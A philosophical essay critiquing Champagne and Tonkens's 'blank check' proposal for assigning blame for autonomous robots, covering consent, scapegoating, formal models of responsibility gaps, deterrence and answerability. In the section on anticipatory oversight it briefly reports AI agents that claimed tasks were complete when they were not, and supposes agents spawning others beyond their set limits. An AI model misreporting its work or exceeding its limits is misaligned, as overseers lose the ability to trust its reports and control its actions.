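Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers by saying that it is part of a parent's role to own up to responsibility for a young child's actions. But in the case they describe, the parent is at fault for deliberately failing to teach the child how to behave. Few people would blame parents who had done their best and had no warning, which is how Simpson and Müller describe the parents of James Bulger's killers. We might still expect parents to pay for a window their child has broken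 without thinking that they deserve punishment for it.

A parent who vouches for a grown child's mortgage has no control over the payments and is not at fault if they stop. The bank has a claim on her only because she signed, so a signature can create an obligation. But that obligation is a debt, in an amount set by the contract. The bank wants its money and has no reason to think the parent dishonest because her child stopped paying. Champagne and Tonkens also mention people who vouch for friends looking for work. If the friend turns out to be a thief, the person who recommended him loses some credibility with the employer, but the police don't arrest her for the theft.

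Champagne and Tonkens discuss a case of this kind. A parent hires a neighbour as a babysitter because the neighbour promised to be good, and the neighbour kills the child. Nobody takes the parent to court for murder. Champagne and Tonkens explain this by saying that the neighbour can experience whatever retribution follows a trial, whereas a robot can't. But if the neighbour had died of a heart attack that night, nobody would be left to punish, and the courts still wouldn't try the parent for murder.

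They could reply that the parent never vouched for the neighbour. But even if the child's grandmother had recommended the neighbour and told the whole family, "I'll answer for her," it would be bizarre to try the grandmother for murder, though she would owe the parents an explanation and they might never forgive her. The existing practices support the idea that people can agree to explain, to pay or to risk their positions, but give much less support to the idea that a careful person can become a fitting target of punishment by agreeing to it.

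### From weapons to all robots

In 2023 Champagne and Tonkens extended the blank check to every autonomous robot, including those that deliver goods or guard buildings. The signer is now the activator, the person whose decision sets the machine running, and no longer has to be a president or a general. They compare the blank check with four other responses to the responsibility gap, which they classify by who proposes that a particular person should answer and whether the proposal comes before or after the harm.

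| Response | Who proposes it | When | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank check | The person who will answer | Before the harm | Just |
| Framing | Other people | Before the harm | Unjust, because the choice is arbitrary and the person never agreed |
| Scapegoat | Other people | After the harm | Unjust, because the person had nothing to do with the harm |
| Martyr | The person who will answer | After the harm | Unjust even though the person is willing, and volunteers may be scarce |
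| Pretense | People who treat the robot as if it cared about blame | After the harm | Mock justice, because the robot feels nothing |

Champagne and Tonkens support the ranking with two versions of a story. In the first, someone else activates a robot that kills innocent people, and a mob decides to blame you. In the second, you activate the robot yourself, after winning over a nervous public by promising to answer for anything terrible it does. They say the mob's desire to blame you seems far more justified in the second version.

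The second version changes two things, because you both promise to accept blame and activate the robot. To see what the promise contributes, we have to change them separately. Suppose you activated the robot, knowing that it might kill people, but promised nothing. You would still seem to have a great deal to answer for. Now suppose you made the promise, but a stranger activated the robot without asking you. It would seem odd to blame you for the killings, though people might think you were foolish. So the activation seems to matter more than the promise.

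Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a trained commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that kills civilians. Champagne and Tonkens claim them as allies, saying that they end up endorsing a blank check. But on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view, the commander is culpable because she decided to deploy the system, whether or not she agreed beforehand to take the blame.

### Framings, scapegoats and martyrs

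Champagne and Tonkens say that a group frames someone when it makes her answerable in advance, without her agreement, for harm a robot might do. They argue that this wrongs her even if the robot never hurts anyone, and that it undermines trust in the justice system because nobody can know who will be next. Both points seem right if the group chooses someone at random. But a group can have good reasons for its choice. A town might announce that the owner of each delivery robot will answer for accidents on the pavement, because the owner earns money from the robot and can take it off the street. Anyone who dislikes that rule can avoid owning a robot.

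Champagne and Tonkens could say that people who buy a robot knowing the rule have agreed to it. That is plausible, but if owning something under a known rule counts as consent, a great many laws are blank checks, and the signature and the public ceremony are unnecessary. If it doesn't count, their argument condemns the town's rule for framing owners, though most people would see nothing unjust in the rule.

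They object to scapegoating because the person blamed had no connection with the harm. An autonomous robot's decisions are its own, they write, so not even God as the detective could find a direct connection between the accused human and the robot's crime. They see that this objection might also apply to ordinary law, which judges people after the event and without asking their permission. They reject the reply that citizens have tacitly agreed to the law, because such agreement is too general to explain why one particular person should answer for one particular robot. On their view, the law avoids scapegoating only if the person has freely given a "blank check" accepting blame in advance.

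The law avoids scapegoating without requiring anyone to accept blame beforehand. Courts convict a burglar who never volunteered, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because he committed the burglary. Scapegoating is wrong because the person blamed is innocent, and it would be just as wrong if the innocent person had been chosen in advance. So neither the timing nor the lack of an offer explains the injustice. An officer might launch an autonomous aircraft without telling anyone or signing to accept responsibility. If blame is just only when a person has accepted it in advance, she escapes blame because she never accepted it. Champagne and Tonkens clearly don't want this result, since they say that no properly functioning community can license people to press the button and run. But to condemn her, they need to say that launching the aircraft without vouching for it was itself wrong, which is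 a judgment about her fault and doesn't depend on her consent.

Champagne and Tonkens argue that a just community should turn down a martyr who offers to take the blame after a harm she had no part in, and perhaps offer her counselling or a medal instead. For example, a Hollywood celebrity can't ask to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. They distinguish this from Enoch's example of a parent who takes responsibility for a teenage son's crime, because everyone already knows whose son he is. They add that if we wait until after a disaster to look for volunteers, there may not be any.

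Champagne and Tonkens are right about the celebrity. The harder case is someone like the head engineer of the company that built the robot, who comes forward after a death and says the family should direct its questions to her. Here Champagne and Tonkens fall back on their strict definition of autonomy, which leaves no room for a volunteer who is connected to the robot but didn't determine what it did. Most engineers and owners would be in that position.

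What the engineer is offering also matters. It would be wrong to let her go to prison for something she didn't do, but it wouldn't be unjust to let her explain how the robot worked and apologise. Champagne and Tonkens say that such an apology would go beyond duty and wouldn't fix anything, because it falls short of blame. A family that wants to know why their daughter died might disagree. The shortage of volunteers is a good reason to find someone beforehand, but not to turn away a suitable person who comes forward afterwards.

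### What vouching can't do

Champagne and Tonkens say a person can't accept blame in advance for a robot in private, just as she can't marry without a witness and the right documents. Other people have to know about the promise to hold her to it. A record of the promise also protects her by showing what she agreed to, so that others can't invent an agreement later. She must also be able to understand that the robot might cause harm, so a four-year-old holding the remote control could not accept the blame.

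A person also cannot vouch for someone who is already responsible for himself. If someone announces that she is responsible for whatever the Pope does tomorrow, the announcement has no effect, because the Pope is responsible for his own actions. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a trustee whose responsibility ends when the child takes control of the money.

This limit is hard to reconcile with Champagne and Tonkens's analogies. The captain and the parent are supposed to show that vouching works, but a ship's officers and a grown man with a mortgage are responsible for their own actions. If Champagne and Tonkens reply that the captain takes on only part of the responsibility and leaves the officers with theirs, then the analogy doesn't show that someone can take on all of it, as a military officer must for a machine that can't bear any.

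A better explanation of why nobody can vouch for the Pope may be that a stranger has no say in what he does or whether he does anything at all. If so, a stranger can't vouch for a robot either. The 2013 paper allowed for a signer whose only causal link to the robot's actions was the agreement. In the 2023 paper, the signer is the person who activates the robot, which would otherwise do nothing. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it also means that the agreement is no longer her only link to the harm.

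### Willing, but as a condition of the job

Champagne and Tonkens say that the officer must accept blame willingly, and also that accepting it is "a nonnegotiable condition" of her position. For a president, these requirements may not conflict, since people freely take jobs with terms they can't negotiate. She didn't have to run for office, and Champagne and Tonkens say that holding it would not depend on being willing to use the machines. She has to answer for them only if she deploys them.

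It is less clear what happens when a new president takes over while her predecessor's machines are already on patrol. If taking office means accepting blame in advance, she answers from her first day for machines that she didn't choose and may know little about. Asking her to sign before each deployment would solve this, and she would be better informed. But she could then refuse to sign and keep her job, so accepting blame would no longer be a condition of holding it.

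The later paper replies to the charge that such conditions amount to framing. Champagne and Tonkens say that whoever accepts a post with a code of conduct, as in an office or a research lab, accepts the duties that the code defines, which may include answering for a robot. They contrast this with people who have been "voluntold", or told to volunteer. The reply works for someone who reads the terms before taking the job. It works less well for a radiologist who has been at a hospital for 20 years when the managers announce that, from Monday, she will answer for software that reads scans without her. That isn't the role she accepted, even though it is well defined.

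Someone pressed to accept blame in advance could resign, but whether that makes her consent free depends on what counts as coercion. According to Champagne and Tonkens, someone forced to sign against her will is not liable, and the person who forced her is arguably responsible for the machine instead. A threat of court martial would clearly be coercion, but the threat of a poor performance review is harder to classify. Counting it as coercion would invalidate most signatures in an army, where superiors control almost everyone's career, while not counting it would leave people who are pressured into volunteering (the "voluntold") without protection.

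Making the coercer answer conflicts with the rest of the proposal, though it seems fair. The coercer never vouched for the machine. If only those who have made themselves answerable can justly take the blame, he is in the same position as the programmer, and he may have less influence than the programmer on the machine's choice of target. We think he should answer because he did something wrong. But if wrongdoing is enough to make someone answer for an autonomous machine, the blank check isn't the only just way to find a responsible person.

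Pressure can also come from merely being asked. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that people are sometimes worse off for having an option, whichever way they choose. Champagne and Tonkens deny that the blank check is necessarily an option of this kind. They seem right about a president, whose job is to make such decisions. But a general might ask a major, in front of her colleagues, whether she trusts the new aircraft enough to sign for it. If she signs, she risks prison. If she refuses, she looks timid or disloyal, which she wouldn't have if the general had never asked. She also can't choose to leave the machines unused, though the general may be able to.

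### Who would have to sign

Champagne and Tonkens expect the first signers to be prominent people, because autonomous robots will at first be rare and expensive. They admit that powerful people often escape punishment or get off lightly, but reply that accepting blame in advance at least makes it clear whom to blame. But signing is not much of a sacrifice for someone no court will try. Anyone who treats it as a sacrifice is relying on the same institutions that let powerful people off.

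Under US military policy, the person who signs could be of much lower rank. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, says that in the American position the commander or operator remains accountable for the outcome. Which of them it is matters a great deal to this proposal, because the commander has the prestige that is supposed to compensate for the risk and can cancel the mission, while the operator may have neither the prestige nor the choice. Champagne and Tonkens note that the US military certifies its equipment as fit for service, which makes the operator, not the manufacturer, solely responsible for it. They recognise that neither party can be certain what an autonomous machine will do. An operator who signed for one could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

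The proposal offers subordinates some protection. A commander ordered to deploy autonomous systems could formally state whether she is following the order willingly and whether she accepts responsibility for the outcome. Frontline soldiers could do the same. A soldier could therefore refuse the blame, but the proposal includes no explicit right to refuse the order. She might have to launch the aircraft and then rely on her statement to show that she was unwilling.

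The form could also protect people who don't deserve it. Suppose a soldier has good reason to think that the aircraft will bomb a column of surrendering troops. She records that she is unwilling and launches it anyway. She has still helped cause the massacre, and her statement that she accepts no responsibility shouldn't excuse her. An inquiry could treat the statement as evidence that she was under pressure, and weigh it along with what she knew and what would have happened if she had disobeyed.

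In civilian life it may be hard to say who the activator is. Champagne and Tonkens think the blank check avoids the problem of many hands because, however many engineers and investors contribute, the robot does nothing until one person switches it on. But in a delivery company, the directors decide to buy the robots, a manager schedules them, and an employee presses the button. The employee is easy to identify but has the least say in whether the robots run. If the activator is the person who makes the decision, the directors or the manager should sign, and they may disagree about which of them decided.

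A single signer might also be responsible for too many machines. Champagne and Tonkens ask whether one person could accept responsibility for an AI that runs in many robots, and they mention Elon Musk and Tesla's robots, but don't claim to have an answer. An executive who vouches for 100,000 robots can lose only one career and serve only one lifetime in prison. If the robots harm hundreds of people, it is hard to see how punishing her could give each of them the retribution that the blank check was meant to provide.

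## Whether a person's consent can be a necessary condition for activation

Champagne and Tonkens want people to leave every autonomous robot switched off until someone has vouched for it. In their 2023 paper they argue that this requirement would also connect the signer with any harm that followed:

1. A robot runs only if someone has vouched for it.
2. So if nobody had vouched for this robot, it would not have run, and the people it killed would be alive.
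3. The signer therefore made the killings possible, although she didn't choose them and her signature couldn't steer the robot.
4. That connection, together with her agreement to accept blame, makes it fitting to blame her.

A martyr's offer to take the blame after a massacre does not connect her to the massacre in this way, because it would have happened without her offer.

This is a change from their first paper, published in 2015, where they wrote that the blank check "retains the noncausal imputation involved in scapegoating while dropping its arbitrariness". By 2023 they wanted some causal link. They weakened what Taddeo and Blanchard call the causality condition, which requires a causal connection between a responsible person's decision and its effects, so that merely activating the robot is enough. They add that one could analyse the link in terms of what would otherwise have happened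 instead of what caused what. The change helps them rule out martyrs, but it also makes the president in the first paper look rather like a martyr, since her only link to the robot's acts might be her agreement.

The argument combines three claims. The first is that vouching is in fact necessary, which depends on how people build and guard the machines. The second is that a rule should make it necessary, which depends mostly on how people would behave under the rule. The third is that being necessary for a harm can make a person blameworthy. Someone could reject the third claim and still want the rule. The rule also wouldn't guarantee that vouching is necessary in fact, because people could break it, as some people drive without the licence the law requires. If someone starts a robot that nobody has vouched for, there is no signer to blame, and the victims are in the position the rule was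 supposed to prevent.

### Being necessary for a harm

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define a person as responsible for an outcome if she could have done something that would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. This fits the argument well, because a robot that an activator leaves off can't kill anyone. But the definition also covers Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit his car from behind. He would have avoided the crash by driving on, whereas the lorry driver couldn't have avoided it even by braking. The definition therefore makes the uncle solely responsible, yet few people would blame a driver for stopping at a yellow light.

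Champagne and Tonkens require the signer to agree to accept blame, not only to be necessary for the robot's activation. But they think being necessary also carries some blame of its own, and say that pressing the button "lays quite a bit of blame at the button-pusher's feet". Many other people were necessary too, including the financier who made the company possible and the engineers who built the robot. If being necessary makes the activator blameworthy, it should make them blameworthy too, and the problem of many hands returns.

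Champagne and Tonkens answer that the activator comes last, but she couldn't activate the robot if the engineers hadn't built it. The robot also makes its own decision after she starts it, so she isn't quite last. If her later choice excuses the engineers, the robot's decision should excuse her too. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that only a responsible agent's choice can excuse the people who came before, and the robot isn't one. This would make the activator the last person whose choice counts, but it wouldn't excuse everyone before her. An engineer who hid a fault in the robot's brakes, for example, would deserve more blame than the activator who trusted him.

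The last person to choose is sometimes the only one responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a salsa team of three, Ann, Bob and Charles, that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting one another, nobody can guarantee a match. But if Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. Bob and Charles are not responsible because neither could have guaranteed a match. In the robot's case, by contrast, everyone whose contribution was indispensable could have prevented the harm by withholding it. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, and they point out that putting the choices in order can't remove it, because each person still has a sure way to prevent the outcome.

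The activator's consent may not have been necessary. Suppose a general needs one signature to launch an aircraft, and two majors are willing to give it. The first signs, and the aircraft bombs a village. If she had refused, the second would have signed and the same aircraft would have taken off. The bombing still required someone's signature, but not hers in particular.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a similar case. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its waste, and factory B then decides not to. On the paper's definition, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. Factory A couldn't have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because factory B might have dumped its own waste instead. Factory B couldn't have saved them either, because factory A had already dumped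 enough to kill them.

That can't be the right view of blame, since factory A poisoned the river. Lawyers have a more forgiving test of causation, which *The Accountability Horizon* uses to support one of its premises. An act passes if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The first major's signature was a necessary part of the conditions that actually launched the aircraft, even though a replacement was available, so the test restores her connection with the bombing. But the financier also passes, even if other banks were eager to lend, so the test doesn't show why the major should be the one to take the blame.

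Jiang and Naumov offer another way to find someone responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. A person has it if she could have prevented a situation in which nobody is responsible. Factory A has it because, if it had held back, factory B would clearly have been responsible for any dead fish. Another of their examples is a conference chair who never assigns a reviewer to a paper. They prove that if each of several agents acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level. A hospital manager who lets a diagnostic program run without naming anyone to answer for it seems to be in the chair's position, so she would have second-order responsibility whether or not she had agreed to it.

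It is therefore reasonable to require that anyone who vouches for a system be necessary to its activation, since this rules out celebrities and other strangers. But this requirement doesn't explain why the activator deserves blame when the financier doesn't. That explanation has to come from what the activator agreed to or what she knew when she decided.

### Committees, dictators and shares of responsibility

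An organisation could let a committee, rather than one signer, decide whether to activate a robot. Suppose three managers vote separately on whether a robot is safe, lawful and affordable. One thinks it is unsafe, another unlawful, and the third unaffordable. Each question passes two to one, so the committee approves a robot that every member thinks it should reject.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is absent when people act jointly. However, their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), shows that preserving it can be difficult. They say there is a void when nobody is responsible for an outcome, and fragmentation when different people are responsible for different features of it. They prove that, for a large class of situations, any procedure that avoids both must be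 a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. As Jiang and Naumov explain, a single vote can rarely guarantee that a committee rejects something, so the theorem uses a weaker idea of responsibility, in which a member is responsible if she didn't take the most effective action open to her to prevent the outcome.

Fragmentation may be acceptable, and a company that accepts it doesn't need a dictator. If the robot's brakes fail and it injures someone, the victim can question the two managers who voted that it was safe. She has little reason to question the third about safety, since he voted the other way.

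*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when everyone has full information and the decision is yes or no, the only procedure that avoids a responsibility gap is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group settles on one person who then decides. The result no longer holds if the group can also answer "maybe", and it becomes more complicated when people lack information. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure that avoids making too many people responsible must also be an elected dictatorship, and that with only two agents it must be a plain dictatorship.

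Jiang and Naumov caution that these results cover only particular classes of procedure. They say that many less trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion, though these may be hard to find. They conclude that there is no efficient general way to check whether a procedure leaves a gap, even if everyone acts once in a fixed order. A company could work through every case for a committee of three, but not for a chain of hundreds of people and machines.

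If nobody may start the robot without one named person's signature, that person has less power than the elected dictator in these theorems. The dictator can bring about either outcome, but the signer can guarantee only that the robot does no harm, by leaving it off. Once it is on, the outcome depends on the robot. The theorems give an organisation some reason to put one person in charge of activation if it wants a single person to be responsible for that decision, but they don't show that she is to blame for what the robot does afterwards.

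*The Accountability Horizon* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about groups in which people and AI agents respond to one another. It proposes four requirements for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

- Anyone who bears responsibility must have made a causal difference to the outcome.
- A person's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given her action and what she knew.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
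- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and machines. For example, a doctor might correct a diagnostic program that then adapts to her corrections. The paper scores each machine's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying how far it acts outside what people would approve by how independent its beliefs are of theirs. If the least autonomous machine in the loop scores *a*, there are some outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. The *n* members' shares of responsibility then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 100% whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For three members, that threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a trading system scores 0.7, so the shares add up to at most 90% and nobody can bear the remaining 10%. More audits wouldn't help unless they also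 made the machines less autonomous.

The proof assumes that each machine mixes behaviour that follows human wishes with behaviour of its own, and that the effects of feedback die down. It doesn't apply to a machine that only sends its results to people and never adapts to their replies. The paper's tests used 3,000 randomly generated systems, which can confirm that the formulas are consistent but not that real organisations behave this way.

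According to the paper, a group can account for all the responsibility by naming one human overseer, but this violates the first two requirements if she had no effect on the outcome. Someone whose signature is needed to start the loop is a better candidate because she does affect its outcomes, although the proof treats people outside the loop as having no effect. The limit on foresight still applies to her. If she knew only that there was a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster, she could take on at most 0.1% of the responsibility, which leaves almost all of the missing tenth unassigned.

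That limit is hard to accept, because it means that a man who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger could bear at most a sixth of the responsibility for the stranger's death. Treating responsibility as a fixed quantity to share out is also odd, because two people who plan a murder together can both be fully responsible for it. The paper acknowledges that the impossibility disappears if the requirement to have made a causal difference applies only to the group as a whole. So the theorem may be a better argument against two of its own requirements than against holding people to account.

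### Whether the machine really waits for consent

A manufacturer could fit a robot with a lock that opens only with an authorised person's key or code. Activation would then require the key or code, but not the person's consent. A thief could use the key, and an assistant could type in his manager's code while she is on holiday. Better identity checks would help prevent both, but no lock can detect whether the authorised person is activating the robot willingly or because her boss is pressuring her.

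An organisation might also require two people to start the robot together. This makes a reckless start less likely, but either of them could have prevented the harm, so both are responsible on Jiang and Naumov's definition and each may blame the other. Requiring two people to *stop* the robot would be worse. Jiang and Naumov note that in many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves innocent, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither could have saved him alone. An organisation that wants someone to answer for a robot should therefore let any one of several people switch it off.

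Requiring someone's consent before activation is harder to enforce for software than for a robot, because people can copy software. Someone may vouch for a program in one hospital while a stranger runs a stolen copy elsewhere without her signature. Champagne and Tonkens quote Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who said in a 2023 video that a company should be responsible if its language model leaks and someone uses it. They reply that an engineer or chief executive can fairly protest that she had nothing to do with what the machine decided. But if the company left the files unprotected, it still has to answer for that, whether or not anyone vouched for the copy.

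Machines can also start other machines. A shop owner might vouch for a purchasing agent, which starts a second agent to compare prices, which starts several more to negotiate with suppliers. No person decided to start the later ones. A blank check covers "whatever events ensue", so on a literal reading the owner answers for all of them, and none would have run if she hadn't started the first. But a burglar's thefts also wouldn't have happened if his great-grandmother had never had children, and she isn't responsible for them. The owner's decision to start the first agent matters less as the chain gets longer.

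If the agent had to wait for the owner's signature each time it started another agent, it would be much less useful, and she would probably stop reading the requests after a while. She could instead decide beforehand how many agents it may start, what they may do and when they must shut down, which would give her a fair idea of what she was signing for. But if the agent broke those limits, she could say that she had never vouched for that, and a blank check is meant to rule out that excuse.

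A similar difficulty arises when time passes between the consent and the harm. An engineer might vouch for a warehouse robot in January and leave the company in March. Her successors give the robot new software and heavier loads, and in November it crushes a worker. If she hadn't vouched for it, the worker would be alive. But he would also be alive if the warehouse manager had switched the robot off in October. The reasoning that connects the engineer with the death therefore applies to the manager too, who knew more after nine more months of experience with the robot and could still switch it off.

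It would make sense for consent to expire, so that someone has to vouch for the robot again to keep it running. This fits Champagne and Tonkens's requirement that people accept blame before they know what the robot will do, because each renewal covers harm that hasn't happened yet. Each signer would also know more than the last. The consent should end early if the robot gets a major update or the signer loses the power to switch it off. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight or a program that controls a patient's breathing, can't safely stop on a fixed date, so someone would have to arrange a safe handover first. A doctor who has to choose between signing and shutting down a ward may feel she has little choice.

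Recent work on oversight treats the period before a machine runs as a chance to control it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Having to approve every reply would defeat most of the purpose of using the agent. They suggest that she instead write a "normative agenda" in advance, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the commitments it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what it did and revises the agenda. There might be a good reason for each meeting the agent declines, for example, but most of the people it turns away might be students who need her supervision. She would notice this only by looking at the whole week, and could then add the duty to her students that she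 hadn't thought to include.

Champagne and Tonkens accept that vouching for a robot doesn't steer it, whereas an agenda is useful only if it changes what the agent does. They might say that an agent that reliably follows an agenda isn't truly autonomous and doesn't need a blank check. That would be true of many agents that people want to use. But it is uncertain how reliably current agents would follow an agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a live test that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. Someone who relied on such reports would revise the agenda based on false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent if they can't properly write, inspect and revise its agenda.

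They also base the duty to maintain the agenda on a person's role, and call for a broader revision when her role or institution changes. This supports the idea that consent should lapse when the signer leaves. The engineer who left the warehouse in March can no longer inspect the robot or change its instructions, but her successor can. She may still have to explain why she approved the robot in January.

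### Deterrence and over-caution

Even if a person isn't blameworthy just because their consent was necessary, a rule that requires someone to vouch for a robot might prevent harm. Champagne and Tonkens expect someone who faces punishment to train the robot for longer and to think twice before switching it on. They claim that none of the four rival responses has this effect. Scapegoats and martyrs, for example, take the blame only after the disaster has happened. But people are deterred by knowing beforehand that they will be punished, and this doesn't require their consent. If a town announces that owners will answer for their delivery robots, the owners have the same reason to be careful.

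How well the threat works depends on its size. Suppose an activator goes ahead only if her own benefit exceeds the probability of a disaster times the penalty as she feels it. In the invented numbers that follow, the benefit to society includes the activator's own.

| | Worthwhile machine | Harmful machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of disaster | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Harm if it happens | $50m | $50m |
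| Expected harm | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Benefit to society | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Activator's own benefit | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Penalty as she feels it | $10m | $2m |
| Expected penalty | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Her decision | Leaves it off | Switches it on |

Society could expect to gain $50,000 from the first machine, but the activator leaves it off because she would bear a large risk for a small reward. The second machine has an expected cost to society of $400,000, but she switches it on because the penalty is capped at $2m. Such a cap is realistic, since there is a limit to what one person can lose.

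The activator's interests match society's if the penalty makes her bear the same share of the harm as she gets of the benefit. In the first case she gets a twentieth of the benefit, so the right penalty is a twentieth of the $50m harm, or $2.5m. In the second she gets three tenths, so it is $15m. Champagne and Tonkens's claim about deterrence therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty, although they say that the exact nature of the punishment is unimportant for their philosophical purposes. It may be unimportant to their argument about justice.

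The model so far leaves out the activator's chance to make the machine safer, which is a large part of what they have in mind. Suppose she can pay $1,000 for a test that cuts the risk by 70%. In the first case, her expected penalty falls to $3,000, or $4,000 including the cost of the test, so she now switches the machine on, and it is safer than before. In the second case, she also pays for the test, because it cuts her expected penalty from $20,000 to $6,000. The threat of a penalty has made her more careful, but not careful enough, because the expected harm is still $150,000, more than the machine is worth to society.

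She also has to estimate the risk, but Champagne and Tonkens are concerned with machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. They describe vouching as a bet on the robot's good judgment. If ten managers could sign and only one signature is necessary, the most confident manager is likely to sign, and she may be the one who has underestimated the risk most. Before activating the machine, an organisation could reduce this problem by asking the managers who refused to sign what their reasons were.

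Champagne and Tonkens recognise that their rule might leave life-saving machines in storage. They call this "deadly over-caution", a phrase Kazman used to describe slow drug approval. They answer that people can still use less autonomous robots, which might offer most or all of the same benefits and keep a traceable connection to human decisions.

Whether this answer works depends on the task. In the first invented case, the autonomous machine has an expected net benefit of $50,000. A simpler, risk-free machine with a benefit of $60,000 would be better, but if its benefit were only $20,000, society would lose $30,000 by relying on it. Champagne and Tonkens say that freedom helps a robot cope with new situations, so there will be jobs that the simpler machine does worse. The simpler machine may also need more human attention. That is probably a minor burden for a warehouse with staff on every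 shift, but not for the places without pathologists that Matthias's cancer-detection program is meant to serve.

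## Whether blame can be taken on at will, and answerability as the alternative

A rule requiring someone to vouch for a machine could make people more careful even if vouching can't make anyone blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens think vouching can do both. Kiener also thinks taking responsibility could be a normative power, but in 2022 he argued that people can use it to take on only answerability, not blame or punishment.

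### Blame and fault

Kiener says a person is at fault if she did something harmful or wrongful, or failed to do something she had to do, without a justification or an excuse. An officer who launches an autonomous aircraft because it is the best way to relieve a besieged town has a justification, even if the aircraft later bombs prisoners. If she couldn't have discovered the defect that caused the bombing, she has an excuse. The blank check is for officers like her who are not at fault, because an officer at fault is already open to blame and there is no gap in responsibility to fill.

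Kiener argues that this puts the proposal in a dilemma, because the officer's signature doesn't affect whether it is fitting to blame her. Blame is fitting if she is at fault and unfitting if she is not, whether or not she signed.

Kiener checks this against three theories of blame. On one theory, blame is a negative moral judgment about a person or her conduct, which is false of an officer who acted well. On another, it is an emotion such as resentment, which makes no sense towards someone who did nothing to resent. On the third, T. M. Scanlon's, blaming a friend means seeing that her conduct has damaged the friendship and perhaps no longer treating her as a friend. This also requires a fault, because otherwise there would be no reason to end the friendship. Kiener thinks we couldn't distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment without some reference to fault. He adds that a person can't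 make hatred of her fitting by announcing that she deserves it.

Champagne and Tonkens admit that their view departs from mainstream intuitions. They could say that the officer's consent at least makes it fair to blame her, which is partly right. Consent can take away a person's grounds for objecting to blame without making the blame accurate. Suppose a goalkeeper tells his teammates before a match to blame him if they lose, and they lose because of a referee's mistake. He can hardly complain if they grumble at him afterwards, but it is still false that he played badly.

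The same problem affects punishment. The legal philosopher Antony Duff says that a criminal conviction condemns the defendant for doing wrong without justification or excuse, and that the sentence communicates this to her and to the public. A court that convicted the careful officer would tell the public something untrue about her.

### Convicting people who are not to blame

Courts sometimes convict people of crimes without proof that they were to blame. For a strict liability offence, the prosecution has to show only that the defendant did the prohibited thing. Civil law also makes some people pay for harm they caused without fault, but an order to pay compensation doesn't condemn anyone. Champagne and Tonkens might therefore stop relying on moral blame and propose that courts convict the signer of a strict liability offence.

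Kiener gives three reasons why strict criminal liability would be unjust here:

- It normally covers minor offences that help society run smoothly, such as regulatory ones, whereas shooting people who are surrendering is a war crime.
- It normally places the costs of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, whereas a commander uses the weapons for her country and to protect her troops.
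- Most strict liability offences carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for killing innocent people carries a great deal.

The second reason is weaker outside the army, because the owner of a delivery company may well be the person who gains most from its robots. The other two reasons apply to any machine that kills, because they concern what a conviction for a serious crime implies about the person convicted.

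Kiener thinks all three reasons reflect a more general objection, that strict liability puts a heavy burden on people without giving them real control over whether they bear it. A commander asked to agree to liability in advance can refuse, but she decides only once, when she takes the post, and before she can foresee what harm the machines will do. From then on she is in the same position as anyone else under strict liability. The army could let her decide again for each mission, but then she might decline, and nobody would be liable for what the machines did. Kiener's second dilemma is that convicting the commander is unjust if she has little discretion, but the gap may stay open if she has a lot.

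The 2023 version of the blank check answers the second half of this well. If no machine may run until someone has vouched for it, a machine stays off and harms nobody when a commander declines to vouch for it, so her discretion leaves no gap. But even a commander who was entirely free to refuse would be on trial for murder without having murdered anyone, and Kiener's first dilemma applies to her again.

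### Indirect fault and recklessness

Champagne and Tonkens reply that the signer bears some fault, because she switched the machine on and agreed to answer for it. They say this "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", especially when no other kind is available. That qualification is odd, because the lack of anyone else to blame doesn't increase her fault, just as a shopkeeper who sold matches doesn't become guiltier when the police can't find the arsonist.

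Their better argument is about what the signer knew. If a machine causes harm of a kind nobody had thought possible, an unknown unknown, they say the harm is an accident and an engineer can hardly be to blame. But anyone who starts an autonomous machine knows that it may do something she can't predict. They compare her to someone with access to a nuclear briefcase, who ought to know enough about the world to see what firing the missiles would lead to. Where the danger is a known unknown, we can sensibly ask whether she was negligent, callous or short-sighted. They add that "recklessness without any prior precaution(s) is not a virtue".

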